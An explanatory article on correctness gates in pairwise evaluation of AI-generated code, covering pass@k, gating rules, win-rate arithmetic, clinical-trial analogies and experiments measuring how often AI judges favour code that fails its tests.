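# Correctness gates in pairwise evaluation of generated code

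## What a correctness gate is

A correctness gate is a rule that an AI-written program must pass its tests before it can win a comparison or earn credit for quality. Gates combine two ways of scoring code: running it to check the results, and asking a judge, either a person or an AI model, which of two programs is better. Tests can catch bugs that a judge overlooks, and a judge can weigh readability, helpfulness and style, which most tests don't measure. When the two methods disagree, the gate determines which one prevails. Few studies have scored the same pairs of programs with and without a gate, so most of the evidence about gates is indirect and comes from experiments on judges, human votes, reviews of working code and audits of tests.

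### Unit tests and pass@k

A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a given input and checks the result. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list. Program A is tidy and documented:

```python
def largest(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return the largest number in a non-empty list."""
    largest_so_far = 0
    for number in numbers:
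        if number > largest_so_far:
            largest_so_far = number
    return largest_so_far
```

Program B is plain:

```python
def largest(x):
    return sorted(x)[-1]
```

Two unit tests for the task might be:

```python
assert largest([3, 9, 4]) == 9
assert largest([-5, -2, -8]) == -2
```

Both programs return 9 for the list of positive numbers. For the list of negative numbers, Program B correctly returns −2. Program A returns 0, which is not in the list, because it starts its search from zero and no negative number is larger.

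Program A passes only one of its two tests, so by the usual standard it is wrong. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) counts a function as correct only if it passes all its tests, and includes a real example much like Program A. The task was to return the largest negative and the smallest positive integer in a list, using None, Python's empty value, in place of either one if the list had no such number. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote a neat solution that separated the numbers into negatives and positives and replaced an empty group with None. The code then tried to take the maximum of None, which causes a crash. The problem isn't apparent from the code's layout, but the solution fails two of the three tests shown in the paper.

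The standard summary of test results is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to compute it, along with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. An evaluator generates n attempts at a problem, counts the number c that pass, and computes

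pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n all fail. If 3 of 10 attempts pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. The final score is the average over all problems.

Pass@k gives every passing program the same credit, even if it is hard to read. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of AI judges in software engineering, lists naturalness, usefulness and adherence to best practices among the qualities that automated metrics struggle to assess. It also notes that good test suites take a lot of human work.

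### Pairwise comparison and ratings

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two answers to the same task and records which one is better, or a tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a website where visitors type any request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, or press a button marked "tie" or "both are bad". The designers chose comparisons over absolute scores because it is hard to hold a large crowd to one grading standard.

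An AI model can judge the answers instead of a visitor. *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to compare each model's answers to 397 coding problems with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, so that position would not affect the result. The comparison had no correctness gate, and many of the problems could not have had one because unit tests do not suit them.

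A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counted as half. A model with 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses has a win rate of 55%. The treatment of ties matters because ties can be common. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that 20.4% of about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons were ties.

When many models play each other, leaderboards usually turn the results into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each model a rating such that, for two models with ratings a and b,

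P(first model wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Equal ratings mean even odds of winning, and a rating lead of 1 means about a 73% chance. A gate changes the individual results used to calculate ratings, so it can change the ratings as well as win rates.

A judge who only reads Programs A and B could reasonably prefer Program A. It has a description, type labels and clear variable names, and its mistake, starting a running maximum from zero, is easy to miss. Program B has a one-letter argument and sorts a whole list to find a single element, which a strict reader might mark down as wasteful. Yang and colleagues suggest that explanations, formatting and code comments make answers more appealing to people, although they illustrate this with an example and do not isolate the effect.

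### Four outcomes and four rules

Running both programs against the tests has four possible outcomes: both pass, only A passes, only B passes, or both fail. A pair is called a split pair if only one program passes. The example is a split pair in which only B passes. The main gate rules treat the outcomes as follows.

| Rule | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
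| Override rule | Judge decides | A wins | B wins | Evaluator must choose a policy |
| Veto rule | Judge decides | A wins if the judge prefers A; B cannot win | B wins if the judge prefers B; A cannot win | Neither can win |
| Both-pass filter | Judge decides | No comparison | No comparison | No comparison |
| Soft gate | Judge decides, knowing the results | Judge decides, knowing the results | Judge decides, knowing the results | Judge decides, knowing the results |

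The names are labels of convenience for practices that papers describe in different words, and often without naming them at all.

Under the override rule, passing code beats failing code regardless of the judge's verdict. In the example, Program B wins even if every judge prefers Program A. If the judge calls a split pair a tie, the passing program still wins. Evaluators can therefore save money by not running the judge on split pairs.

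Under the milder veto rule, the evaluator discards the judge's preference if the preferred program fails its tests. Suppose Program A fails and Program B passes. B wins if the judge prefers it, but if the judge prefers A, neither program wins, and the evaluator has to decide whether to record a tie or drop the pair. If the judge declares a tie, it stands, because there is no preferred program to disqualify.

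*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) applied a veto of this kind to single answers, in a study whose AI judge often approved code that could not run. An approval counted only if the code was also syntactically valid Python. Program A would pass this gate despite giving a wrong answer, because the gate checks only syntax.

With a both-pass filter, the evaluator compares only pairs in which both programs pass. The example pair is dropped from the results, so the bug in Program A doesn't count against the model that wrote it. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) used this kind of filter in *CodeAssay* on 185 Python tasks, comparing models only on tasks that all of them had solved. That left 120 tasks for their full set of 14 combinations of model and prompt. They measured style and complexity with software tools instead of a judge. They report correctness separately, which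 is necessary because a filtered comparison doesn't show how often each model produces working code.

With a soft gate, the judge sees what happened when the code ran and is instructed to consider it, but still makes the decision. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a soft gate for the AI judge in its automatic benchmark. The judge must look at the execution results first. If both programs ran successfully, it compares screenshots of their output, if there are any. If only one ran, it must work out whether the other failed because of its own code or because of the environment, such as a missing software library, and it must not penalise a program for the environment's limits. If neither ran, it judges correctness by reading the code.

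The execution results in that benchmark are printed output, error messages and screenshots, and there are no unit tests with known right answers. This makes it more attractive to let the judge use discretion, since a crash is weaker evidence of bad code than a wrong answer is. However, a judge under a soft gate doesn't have to act on the results. If it were told that Program A returned 0 where the right answer was −2, it would probably choose Program B, but it could still choose A.

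### When both programs fail

Suppose a third program, C, makes the same mistake as Program A but has no documentation. Neither A nor C passes the tests, so the override rule does not settle which is better. The evaluator has three options.

- Record a tie. This treats all failing code as equally bad, and it pulls both models' win rates towards 50%.
- Discard the pair. The win rate then covers only tasks that at least one of the models solved, so the hardest tasks tend to drop out.
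- Let the judge decide. Program A would probably beat Program C on its documentation, so broken code would earn credit for style, which is much of what a gate exists to prevent. On the other hand, a judge may notice that one failing program is much closer to working than another.

When both programs fail, the veto rule allows only a tie or a discard, because whichever program the judge prefers has failed. Zhuo and colleagues handle this case in two ways. When human voters choose "both bad", the vote counts as a tie in the ratings, but when the AI judge compares two programs that did not run, it can pick a winner. Two evaluations could therefore report different "override" win rates for the same programs, so a reader needs to know which option each one used.

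### Gates and weighted sums

Another way to combine tests with a judge's opinion is to score each and take a weighted sum. Good style can then make up for failed tests. Suppose Program A passes one of two tests, scoring 0.5, and scores 0.9 on style, while Program B passes both tests, scoring 1.0, and scores 0.3 on style. With equal weights, Program A gets 0.70 and Program B gets 0.65, so the program that failed a test wins.

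Giving tests more than about 55% of the total weight would fix this case by putting Program B ahead. But if the suite had 20 tests and Program A failed only one, tests would need more than 92% of the weight. Under the override rule, Program B wins in both cases because a program that fails any test loses to one that passes them all.

The two methods differ less when the test score is binary. If passing scores 1, failing scores 0 and style ranges from 0 to 1, giving the tests any weight above one half puts every passing program ahead of every failing one. The weighted sum then agrees with the override rule on all split pairs, but it still ranks two failing programs by style.

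Siddeeq and colleagues declined to combine their measures into one number, because "any weighting would encode a preference we cannot justify from the data". That is a fair objection to weighted sums, but a gate encodes a preference too, and an extreme one, since no amount of style can make up for one failed test.

Some evaluations add a second gate after the tests. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), an attempt at a programming task must pass mechanical tests and then a quality check based on judges' scores from 0 to 6. Failing either one disqualifies the attempt, regardless of its result on the other. Of 8,707 attempts on one set of tasks, 2,423 passed the tests, and the quality check rejected 50 of those.

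There is also a middle way, which gives failing code partial credit. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, proposed the score

min(1, PASS + EDIT-SIM)

PASS is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 otherwise. EDIT-SIM measures how similar the code's text is to a reference solution, on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. When the two are combined, all passing code scores 1, and failing code scores higher the closer it is to the reference. Passing code still scores higher than failing code, as under the override rule, but two failing programs can now get different scores.

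### The case for and against gating

The simplest argument for a gate is that people want code that works. Chen and colleagues observed that programmers themselves rely on tests, and that teams usually require new code to pass them before accepting it into a project. On this view, Program A's documentation is worth little, or even does harm, because it describes something the function does not do.

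A second argument is that judges miss bugs. Zhuo and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people misjudged whether code was correct when they could not run it. AI judges vary. In *CodeUltraFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 consistently rated solutions higher when they passed their tests, while the older GPT-3.5 rated passing and failing solutions about the same. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) checks judges directly with split pairs, each matching a correct human-written solution with an AI-written one that had failed extensive tests. None of this work measures how a gate affects a comparison between models, but it does show why an evaluator might not want to leave correctness to the judge.

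The main argument against gating is that tests are unreliable. They can accept wrong code (a false pass) or reject acceptable code (a false fail). *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) reports that false passes were common enough in HumanEval that adding 80 times as many tests cut some models' pass@k by up to 28.9%.

The two example programs show the damage this can do. Without the test with negative numbers, Program A passes. If a careless test is then added that requires the function to return 0 for an empty list, although the task promised a non-empty one, Program A still passes because it returns 0, but Program B crashes and fails. The override rule would then pick the wrong program, even if a careful judge had spotted Program A's bug and chosen Program B.

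The other argument against gating is that failing code can still be useful. Dibia and colleagues showed 49 professional programmers HumanEval problems, each with a reference solution and an AI-written attempt, and asked how useful the attempt would be as a starting point. The programmers found 42% of the 213 attempts that failed their tests at least somewhat useful, compared with 97% of the 77 that passed. Usefulness was closely tied to how much effort the code would take to fix, with a correlation of 0.94. For example, programmers valued one failing function, meant to count even and odd numbers, because taking an absolute value was enough to fix it. Program A is just as easy to fix, because the search only needs to start from the first number in the list instead of zero.

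The 42% should not be read as a general rate, because the researchers deliberately picked many problems on which test results and similarity to the reference disagreed, and the models date from 2022 or earlier. The programmers also rated attempts one at a time, so they never chose between a failing program and a passing one. Because they rated 97% of passing code useful, the study gives little reason to think that the override rule often picks the less useful program in a split pair. It gives better evidence against treating all failures as equal. If one failing program needs a small correction and the other needs a complete rewrite, a programmer would much rather have the first, but a gate that records a tie or drops the pair discards that preference.

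## How a gate changes a win rate

Suppose models A and B each write one program for every task in a benchmark, so each task gives one pair. A gate's effect on A's win rate depends on how often each model's programs pass and how the judge votes in each case.

Let s11, s10, s01 and s00 be the shares of pairs in which both programs pass, only A's passes, only B's passes and neither passes. Let q11, q10, q01 and q00 be the judge's rate of preferring A in each of those groups, with a tie counted as half. Without a gate, A's win rate is

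s11·q11 + s10·q10 + s01·q01 + s00·q00

If the evaluator applies the override rule and records a tie when both programs fail, A's win rate becomes

s10 + s11·q11 + s00/2

The difference between the two is the shift that the gate causes:

s10(1 − q10) − s01·q01 + s00(1/2 − q00)

The gate adds s10(1 − q10) to A's win rate for the pairs that only A solved but the judge awarded to B, and subtracts s01·q01 for the pairs that only B solved but the judge awarded to A. The remaining term comes from replacing the judge's verdicts on two failing programs with ties. Pairs in which both programs pass contribute no term because the gate doesn't change their verdicts.

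The shift also has a limit. The gate helps A most if the judge got every split pair wrong that A should have won, got the others right, and always preferred B when both failed. A then gains s10 + s00/2. In the opposite case A loses s01 + s00/2. The override rule therefore can't move the win rate by more than

max(s10, s01) + s00/2

A gate can move the win rate by at most the failure rate of the model that fails more often, minus half the share of tasks that both models fail. If neither model fails more than 10% of the tasks, the gate can't move the win rate by more than 10 percentage points. An evaluator can calculate this limit from the test results before paying for any judging.

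### A worked example

In the following example, A writes code that the judge likes and B writes code that works more often.

| Result of the tests | Pairs per 100 | Judge prefers A | A's wins, no gate | A's wins, override rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 50 | 60% | 30.0 | 30 |
| Only A passes | 8 | 90% | 7.2 | 8 |
| Only B passes | 22 | 40% | 8.8 | 0 |
| Both fail | 20 | 60% | 12.0 | 10 |
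| Total | 100 | | 58.0 | 48 |

A wins 58% of comparisons without a gate and 48% under the override rule, so the gate changes the winner. Most of the ten-point drop comes from the 22 pairs that only B solved. Without the gate, the judge preferred A's broken program in 40% of these pairs, which gave A 8.8 wins. The shift could have been at most 32 points, but it was much smaller because the judge got most of the split pairs right.

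Other rules give other results for the same programs and the same judge. The figures below assume that the judge never declares a tie.

| Rule | Pairs counted, per 100 | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100 | 58.0% |
| Override rule, tie when both fail | 100 | 48.0% |
| Override rule, pair dropped when both fail | 80 | 47.5% |
| Override rule, judge decides when both fail | 100 | 50.0% |
| Veto rule, discarded preferences become ties | 100 | 52.0% |
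| Veto rule, discarded preferences dropped | 70.4 | 52.8% |
| Both-pass filter | 50 | 60.0% |

The veto rule leaves 37.2 preferences for A and 33.2 for B, so A has 53% of the remaining preferences. If the evaluator counts discarded preferences as ties, the veto rule has exactly half the effect of the override rule on split pairs.

The both-pass filter gives A its best result, 60%, because it removes the 22 tasks on which A failed and B succeeded. A soft gate isn't in the table because its effect can't be calculated from votes that the judge cast without seeing the test results.

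The override formula can be rearranged to show how the rule trades correctness against style. If pA and pB are the two models' pass rates, A's win rate is

1/2 + (pA − pB)/2 + s11(q11 − 1/2)

In the example, A passes 58% of the tasks and B passes 72%. This 14-point gap lowers A's win rate by 7 points. Both programs pass on half the tasks, and the judge prefers A's code in 60% of those, 10 points above an even split, which raises A's win rate by 5 points. To reach a 50% win rate, A would have to win 64% of the pairs in which both programs pass.

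### Choosing the rule in advance

Some clinical trials use much the same method as the override rule. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (2025) describes how a statistician compares a treated patient with an untreated one on the most important outcome, such as death. If that doesn't separate them, the statistician moves to a less serious outcome, such as the number of hospital stays, and stops at the first outcome that separates them. The override rule has two such steps, the tests and then the judge.

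Trials often report the net benefit, which is the share of pairs won minus the share lost. Under the override rule with ties, A wins 38 pairs per 100, loses 42 and ties 20, for a net benefit of −0.04. A's net benefit is +0.16 without a gate and +0.04 under the veto rule with ties.

When several reasonable rules disagree, Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, propose listing all the acceptable rules before looking at the results and reporting the smallest net benefit among them. They reject averaging because the average can be positive even when one rule favours the untreated group, as with net benefits of 0.08 and −0.02. To account for uncertainty, they calculate an ordinary lower confidence limit under each rule and take the lowest. If it is above zero, the treatment comes out ahead under every rule on the list.

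Relying on one rule can mislead. In one simulated scenario, the order of the less serious outcomes determined whether the treatment looked good or bad. An analysis using only one order found a benefit in 37% of simulated trials with 300 patients per group, although another acceptable order gave a true net benefit of −0.12.

The same approach would suit a comparison of code. In the worked example, A is not better under every reasonable rule, because the override rule favours B. An evaluator who chose the rule after seeing the table could therefore decide whether A or B wins.

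### When the judge's errors matter

If the judge always prefers the passing program in a split pair, q10 is 1 and q01 is 0. The override rule then affects only pairs in which both programs fail. An evaluator with such a good judge would hardly need a gate, but in experiments, judges that only read code make many mistakes.

The judge's mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose each model is the only one to pass on 15% of tasks, and the judge picks the failing program in 40% of split pairs, whichever model wrote it. The override rule then reverses 12% of all verdicts, but the win rate doesn't change, because A gains 6 points and loses 6. A small shift in the win rate is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise working code. The judge's error rate on split pairs, reported separately for each model, is better evidence.

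The gate changes the win rate substantially only when the judge's errors favour one model, or when one model has many more split pairs (pairs that only it solved) for the judge to get wrong. Both are true in the worked example. The judge is wrong in 10% of the pairs that only A solved and 40% of those that only B solved, and B has nearly three times as many such pairs as A.

These calculations also assume that the tests put every pair in the right group.

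### Why pass rates are not enough

Two models' pass rates do not determine how many pairs will be split. In the worked example, A passes 58% of the tasks and B passes 72%, and 30% of pairs are split. If the models' failures were independent, A alone would pass 16% of the tasks and B alone would pass 30%, so 46% of pairs would be split. With the same judge, the override rule would then lower A's win rate by 11.6 points instead of 10.

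Chance also affects the win rate, because a model can write a correct program on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when two models use the same random numbers to choose their words. In its simplest case, every answer is either good or bad, and each model has a fixed chance of giving a good one. If those chances are 58% and 72% and the models use separate random numbers, the weaker model wins 16% of the time and the stronger one 30%. If they share random numbers, the weaker model never wins and the stronger one wins 14% of the time. The stronger model leads by 14 points either way, but the share of questions on which one model wins falls from 46% to 14%.

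Corvelo Benz and colleagues also constructed a case with three models in which sharing random numbers moves one of them from last place to first, but they count only outright wins. If a tie counts as half a win, the reversal disappears, because sharing random numbers doesn't change any model's lead over the others.

The overlap still matters with a gate because it determines how many pairs the judge decides. If an evaluation publishes all four shares, readers can recalculate the result under a different rule, which they cannot do from the two pass rates alone.

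### When nearly all code passes

Now suppose that both programs pass in 96% of pairs, only A's passes in 1%, only B's in 2% and neither in 1%. The judge behaves as before. A wins 59.9% of comparisons without a gate, 59.1% under the override rule and 60% under the both-pass filter. The choice of rule changes A's win rate by less than one point because the judge decides almost every comparison under all three.

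Some benchmarks have reached this point. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reports that the leading system on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software engineering tasks, had reached 97.00% by September 1, 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ranks Claude Opus 5 first with that score on its leaderboard (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026), followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. It no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

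Those scores alone limit what a gate could do. Claude Opus 5 fails 3.0% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol fails 3.8%. If they never failed the same task, the override rule could move a win rate between them by at most 3.8 points. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed every task that Claude Opus 5 did, the limit would be 2.3 points. Reaching either limit would require a judge that was wrong about every split pair in the same model's favour.

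A model that scores high on one benchmark may still need a gate elsewhere. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its tasks or solutions during training, so they could fail more often on new work. The gate's effect also depends on the opponent. If a model that passes 97% of tasks is compared with one that passes 60%, only one solution passes in at least 37% of pairs, so the gate can change the win rate substantially.

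### What the both-pass filter selects

With a both-pass filter, an evaluator can tell which model writes better code on the tasks both solve. Those tasks tend to be easier, and the set changes with the opponent.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they study quality of life in a trial where some patients die. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, divides patients into four groups according to whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. This is principal stratification, and the groups correspond to the four test results for a pair of programs. Rubin gives an invented example:

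| Patients | Survive if treated | Survive if untreated | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Yes | 900 | 700 |
| 40% | Yes | No | 600 | – |
| 20% | No | Yes | – | 800 |
| 20% | No | No | – | – |

The treatment saves more people than it kills, and it raises quality of life by 200 among those who would survive either way. But a simple comparison of survivors makes it look harmful. Treated survivors average 700, because two thirds of them are frail patients whom the treatment saved, while untreated survivors average 750. These averages describe different groups, so the gap of −50 doesn't measure the treatment's effect on anyone.

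An evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing the average readability of all of A's passing programs with that of all of B's. If A solves more of the hard tasks, and hard tasks need more complicated code, A will look worse at writing readable code. The both-pass filter avoids this by comparing the models only on tasks that both solved.

Evaluating code has an advantage over a medical trial, because both models can attempt every task and the evaluator can see which ones they both solved. In a trial, each patient receives only one of the treatments, so researchers normally can't tell which patients would survive either way, as Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026) explain in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*. In Rubin's example, the trial data alone would be compatible with any effect from −200 to 200 among those patients. The set of tasks that both models solve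 isn't perfectly stable, because another attempt at the same task might turn out differently.

The remaining problem is that the result applies only to the tasks in the group. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Models A and C both solve all the easy tasks and the same 30 hard ones, while model B solves only the easy ones. The judge has no preference between A's code and B's or C's on the easy tasks, but it prefers A's code to C's on 70% of the hard tasks they both solve.

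| Opponent | Tasks both solve | A's win rate, both-pass filter | A's win rate, override rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 easy | 50.0% | 65% |
| C | 60 easy, 30 hard | 56.7% | 56% |

With the filter, B scores as well as A and better than C, even though B's code is no better than C's on the easy tasks and B fails all the hard ones. The filter drops B's comparisons on the hard tasks because B fails them, while C's comparisons on those tasks bring its record below even. The override rule, with ties when both fail, ranks C above B.

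One remedy is to compare models only on the tasks that all of them solved, as Siddeeq and colleagues did. Every pair is then compared on the same tasks, but the set shrinks as models are added. If five models each pass 80% of tasks and their failures are unrelated, 33% of the tasks remain. In practice, models often fail the same hard tasks, so fewer tasks should be lost, but those that remain will be easier on average.

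Another remedy is to report results by difficulty. Rubin recommends using measurements taken before treatment to predict which group each patient belongs to. For code, the equivalent would be a difficulty rating that doesn't depend on the models being compared. In the example, separate results would show that A ties with both opponents on easy tasks, beats C on hard ones, and shares no hard tasks with B.

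Filtering also makes the result less precise. In the first worked example, the filter keeps half the pairs, so on a 100-task benchmark A's 60% win rate is based on 50 comparisons. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, which is too wide to establish that the judge prefers A's code. With 100 comparisons, the same win rate would have an interval from just over 50% to about 70%. To get that precision with the filter, the evaluator would need about 200 tasks.

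*Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) mentions that statisticians can avoid dropping patients by defining an outcome that includes death. The override rule does the equivalent for code by ranking every failing program below every passing one. Rubin is wary of such scores because they mix facts with value judgments. If his four groups were the same size and death scored zero, the average effect of the treatment would be zero, hiding the benefit to people who survive either way. An evaluator can avoid this problem by publishing the filtered win rate and both pass rates alongside the override result.

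### Cycles under thresholds

An evaluator might compare the share of tests each program passes instead of requiring code to pass every test, and ignore small differences because they could be due to the choice of tests. For example, a program might win if its pass rate is more than 10 percentage points higher, and otherwise the one with better style would win.

This sounds reasonable, but it can produce a circle. Suppose a task has 50 tests and three programs get these results:

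| Program | Tests passed | Pass rate | Style rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80% | Third |
| B | 37 | 74% | Second |
| C | 34 | 68% | First |

A leads B by only 6 points on the tests, so B beats A on style. B leads C by 6 points, so C beats B on style. But A leads C by 12 points, so A beats C on the tests. There is no best program, even though the test results and the style ranking are each consistent.

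Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described this kind of rule and named it a lexicographic semiorder. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer treats applicants with similar scores as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one. The small score differences that the employer ignores can add up to one large enough to count.

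Tversky also reported experiments in which some people's choices went in circles in this way. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argued that there is still no unambiguous evidence that people choose like this. This dispute about how people choose doesn't affect the arithmetic for an evaluator who writes the threshold into a scoring rule.

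Leaderboards based on the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent cycles, because the model gives each competitor a single rating. Suppose three code-generating models behave like the three programs on every task. If each pair meets equally often, all three get the same rating, which implies even odds in every match although the results are certain. The ranking also depends on how often each pair meets. If A meets C twice as often as the other pairs meet, A ranks first and C last.

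Fixed bands would prevent this kind of cycle. If the evaluator puts all programs with pass rates of at least 70% in one band and the rest in a lower one, A and B share the top band, B wins on style, and both beat C. But a program at 71% then always beats one at 69%, however much better the second one's style is. A weighted sum of pass rate and style also avoids cycles, since each program gets one score regardless of its opponent, but it lets style make up for failed tests.

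Cycles can still appear when an evaluator adds up results over several tasks, even without a threshold. Suppose models A, B and C all pass three tasks, and the judge ranks them A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (2025) gives a similar example with three medical treatments, each of which beats the next by two wins to one. A correctness gate can't remove such a cycle, because all the code passes and the rankings differ only on quality. The cycle would be visible in a table of results for each pair of models, but not in a single list of ratings.

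## Experiments on AI judges that read code without running it

The value of a correctness gate depends on how often a judge favours code that fails its tests. Researchers have measured this by asking an AI judge whether a single program is correct, and by asking it which is better, a working program or a broken one. The second method is closer to pairwise evaluation, but the most direct before-and-after measurement of a gate comes from verdicts on single programs.

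### A syntax check on approved answers

Fetanat compared an AI judge's scores for the same answers with and without the syntax gate described earlier. The answers came from three versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2024. The first was the base model, the second had extra training that rewarded passing tests, and the third had extra training that rewarded winning an AI judge's approval. Each version wrote 128 answers to each of 421 Python problems. The judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family. It read the problem, a reference solution and the answer, then replied with 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect.

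In an earlier run on the same problems, less than 0.5% of each version's answers were invalid Python. In the new run, the base model's rate stayed at 0.4%, but the test-trained version's rose to 63% and the judge-trained version's to 67%. Nearly all of the errors were extra or mismatched closing brackets, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`. Python won't run any part of a program with such an error.

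The judge had a reference solution to check answers against, but it still approved 61% of the invalid answers from the judge-trained version, compared with 83% of the valid ones. The table shows pass@1 and pass@128. In the rows without tests, an answer passes if the judge approves it.

| Scoring method | Attempts per problem | Base | Test-trained | Judge-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1 | 84.12% | 67.45% | 68.10% |
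| Judge and syntax check | 1 | 83.92% | 30.05% | 27.59% |
| Tests | 1 | 33.74% | 12.39% | 11.42% |
| Judge | 128 | 97.15% | 95.25% | 96.44% |
| Judge and syntax check | 128 | 97.15% | 66.27% | 66.51% |
| Tests | 128 | 44.18% | 30.17% | 28.27% |

With 128 attempts, the judge scores the judge-trained version less than one point below the base model, a gap small enough to be chance. Adding the syntax check widens the gap to 31 points. The base model's score doesn't change, because almost all of its code is valid.

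Sampling more answers hides the damage because pass@128 counts a problem as solved if the judge approves any of the 128 answers. If the judge approves 3% of a model's answers to a problem, and the attempts are independent, at least one of 128 will be approved 98% of the time. A model can therefore break most of its answers with almost no loss in pass@128. The difference reappears with the syntax check because all 128 of the judge-trained version's answers were invalid on 105 of the problems, which alone limits its gated score to 75%.

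Fetanat also added a surplus bracket to nearly all of the base model's answers, so that none was valid. The judge still approved 60% of them, down from 84%, and its pass@32 fell only from 96.2% to 91.9%. A smaller judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, was stricter, approving 30% of the judge-trained version's invalid answers and 82% of its valid ones, so a larger judge isn't always better at noticing broken code.

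These approvals of single answers give a rough pairwise comparison if an approved answer beats a rejected one and all other pairs tie. With ties counted as half a win, the base model's win rate is one half plus half its lead in pass@1. Its win rate against the judge-trained version is 58% with the judge alone, 78% with the syntax check, and 61% with the tests. The result with the tests is close to the ungated one because the tests reject most answers from both versions, so more than half of all pairs tie. The tests were also too strict, since many prompts left out the function name that the tests call. A judge that saw both answers together might vote differently from its separate approvals.

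The results come from one incident of unknown cause. The records of the earlier run are incomplete, so Fetanat could not rule out damaged model files or a fault in loading them. The incident doesn't show that training a model to win a judge's approval makes it write invalid code, and the version trained with tests broke in the same way.

A syntax check is also a very weak gate. It lowers the base model's pass@1 by only 0.2 points, even though the judge's figure is 50 points higher than the figure from the tests. Researchers need pairs with known test results to measure how often judges miss code that runs but gives wrong answers.

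### Choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 such pairs: 2,103 for writing code, 2,409 for repairing it and 840 for writing unit tests. The paper appeared in 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

The problems came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and date from May 2023 to April 2025. For the code-writing task, the researchers had strong 2025 models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answer each problem several times. They ran the answers against LiveCodeBench's tests, then paired a random answer that passed every test with one from the same model that failed at least one test, so every pair is a split pair. They dropped a problem if a model got it right every time or wrong every time.

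The judge first wrote its own solution, then picked the better of two answers and could not declare a tie. The researchers showed it each pair twice, in both orders, and averaged the results. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Released | Reasoning model | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing code, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 62.2% |
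| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2025 | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 56.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 2025 | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | Yes | 66.3% | 70.9% | 43.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 2024 | No | 59.5% | 59.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 2024 | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | No | 53.2% | 57.9% | 43.4% |

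Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better than the others. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained specifically to judge, did worse than Qwen3-8B, a general reasoning model about a ninth of its size. Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the reasoning models checking their own work. That is plausible, but most of these models are also newer and better at writing code, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

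The researchers graded each pair's difficulty by how many strong judges got it right, so low scores on hard pairs are partly a result of the grading method. Still, 829 of the 2,103 code-writing pairs were graded hard, so the judges' mistakes are not confined to a few odd cases.

Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the code. When judges saw only the code from each answer, they averaged 79% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pairs and 62% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's bugs may have been subtler, but its problems were probably also harder, because a problem enters the set only if the model sometimes fails it, and a stronger model fails fewer easy problems.

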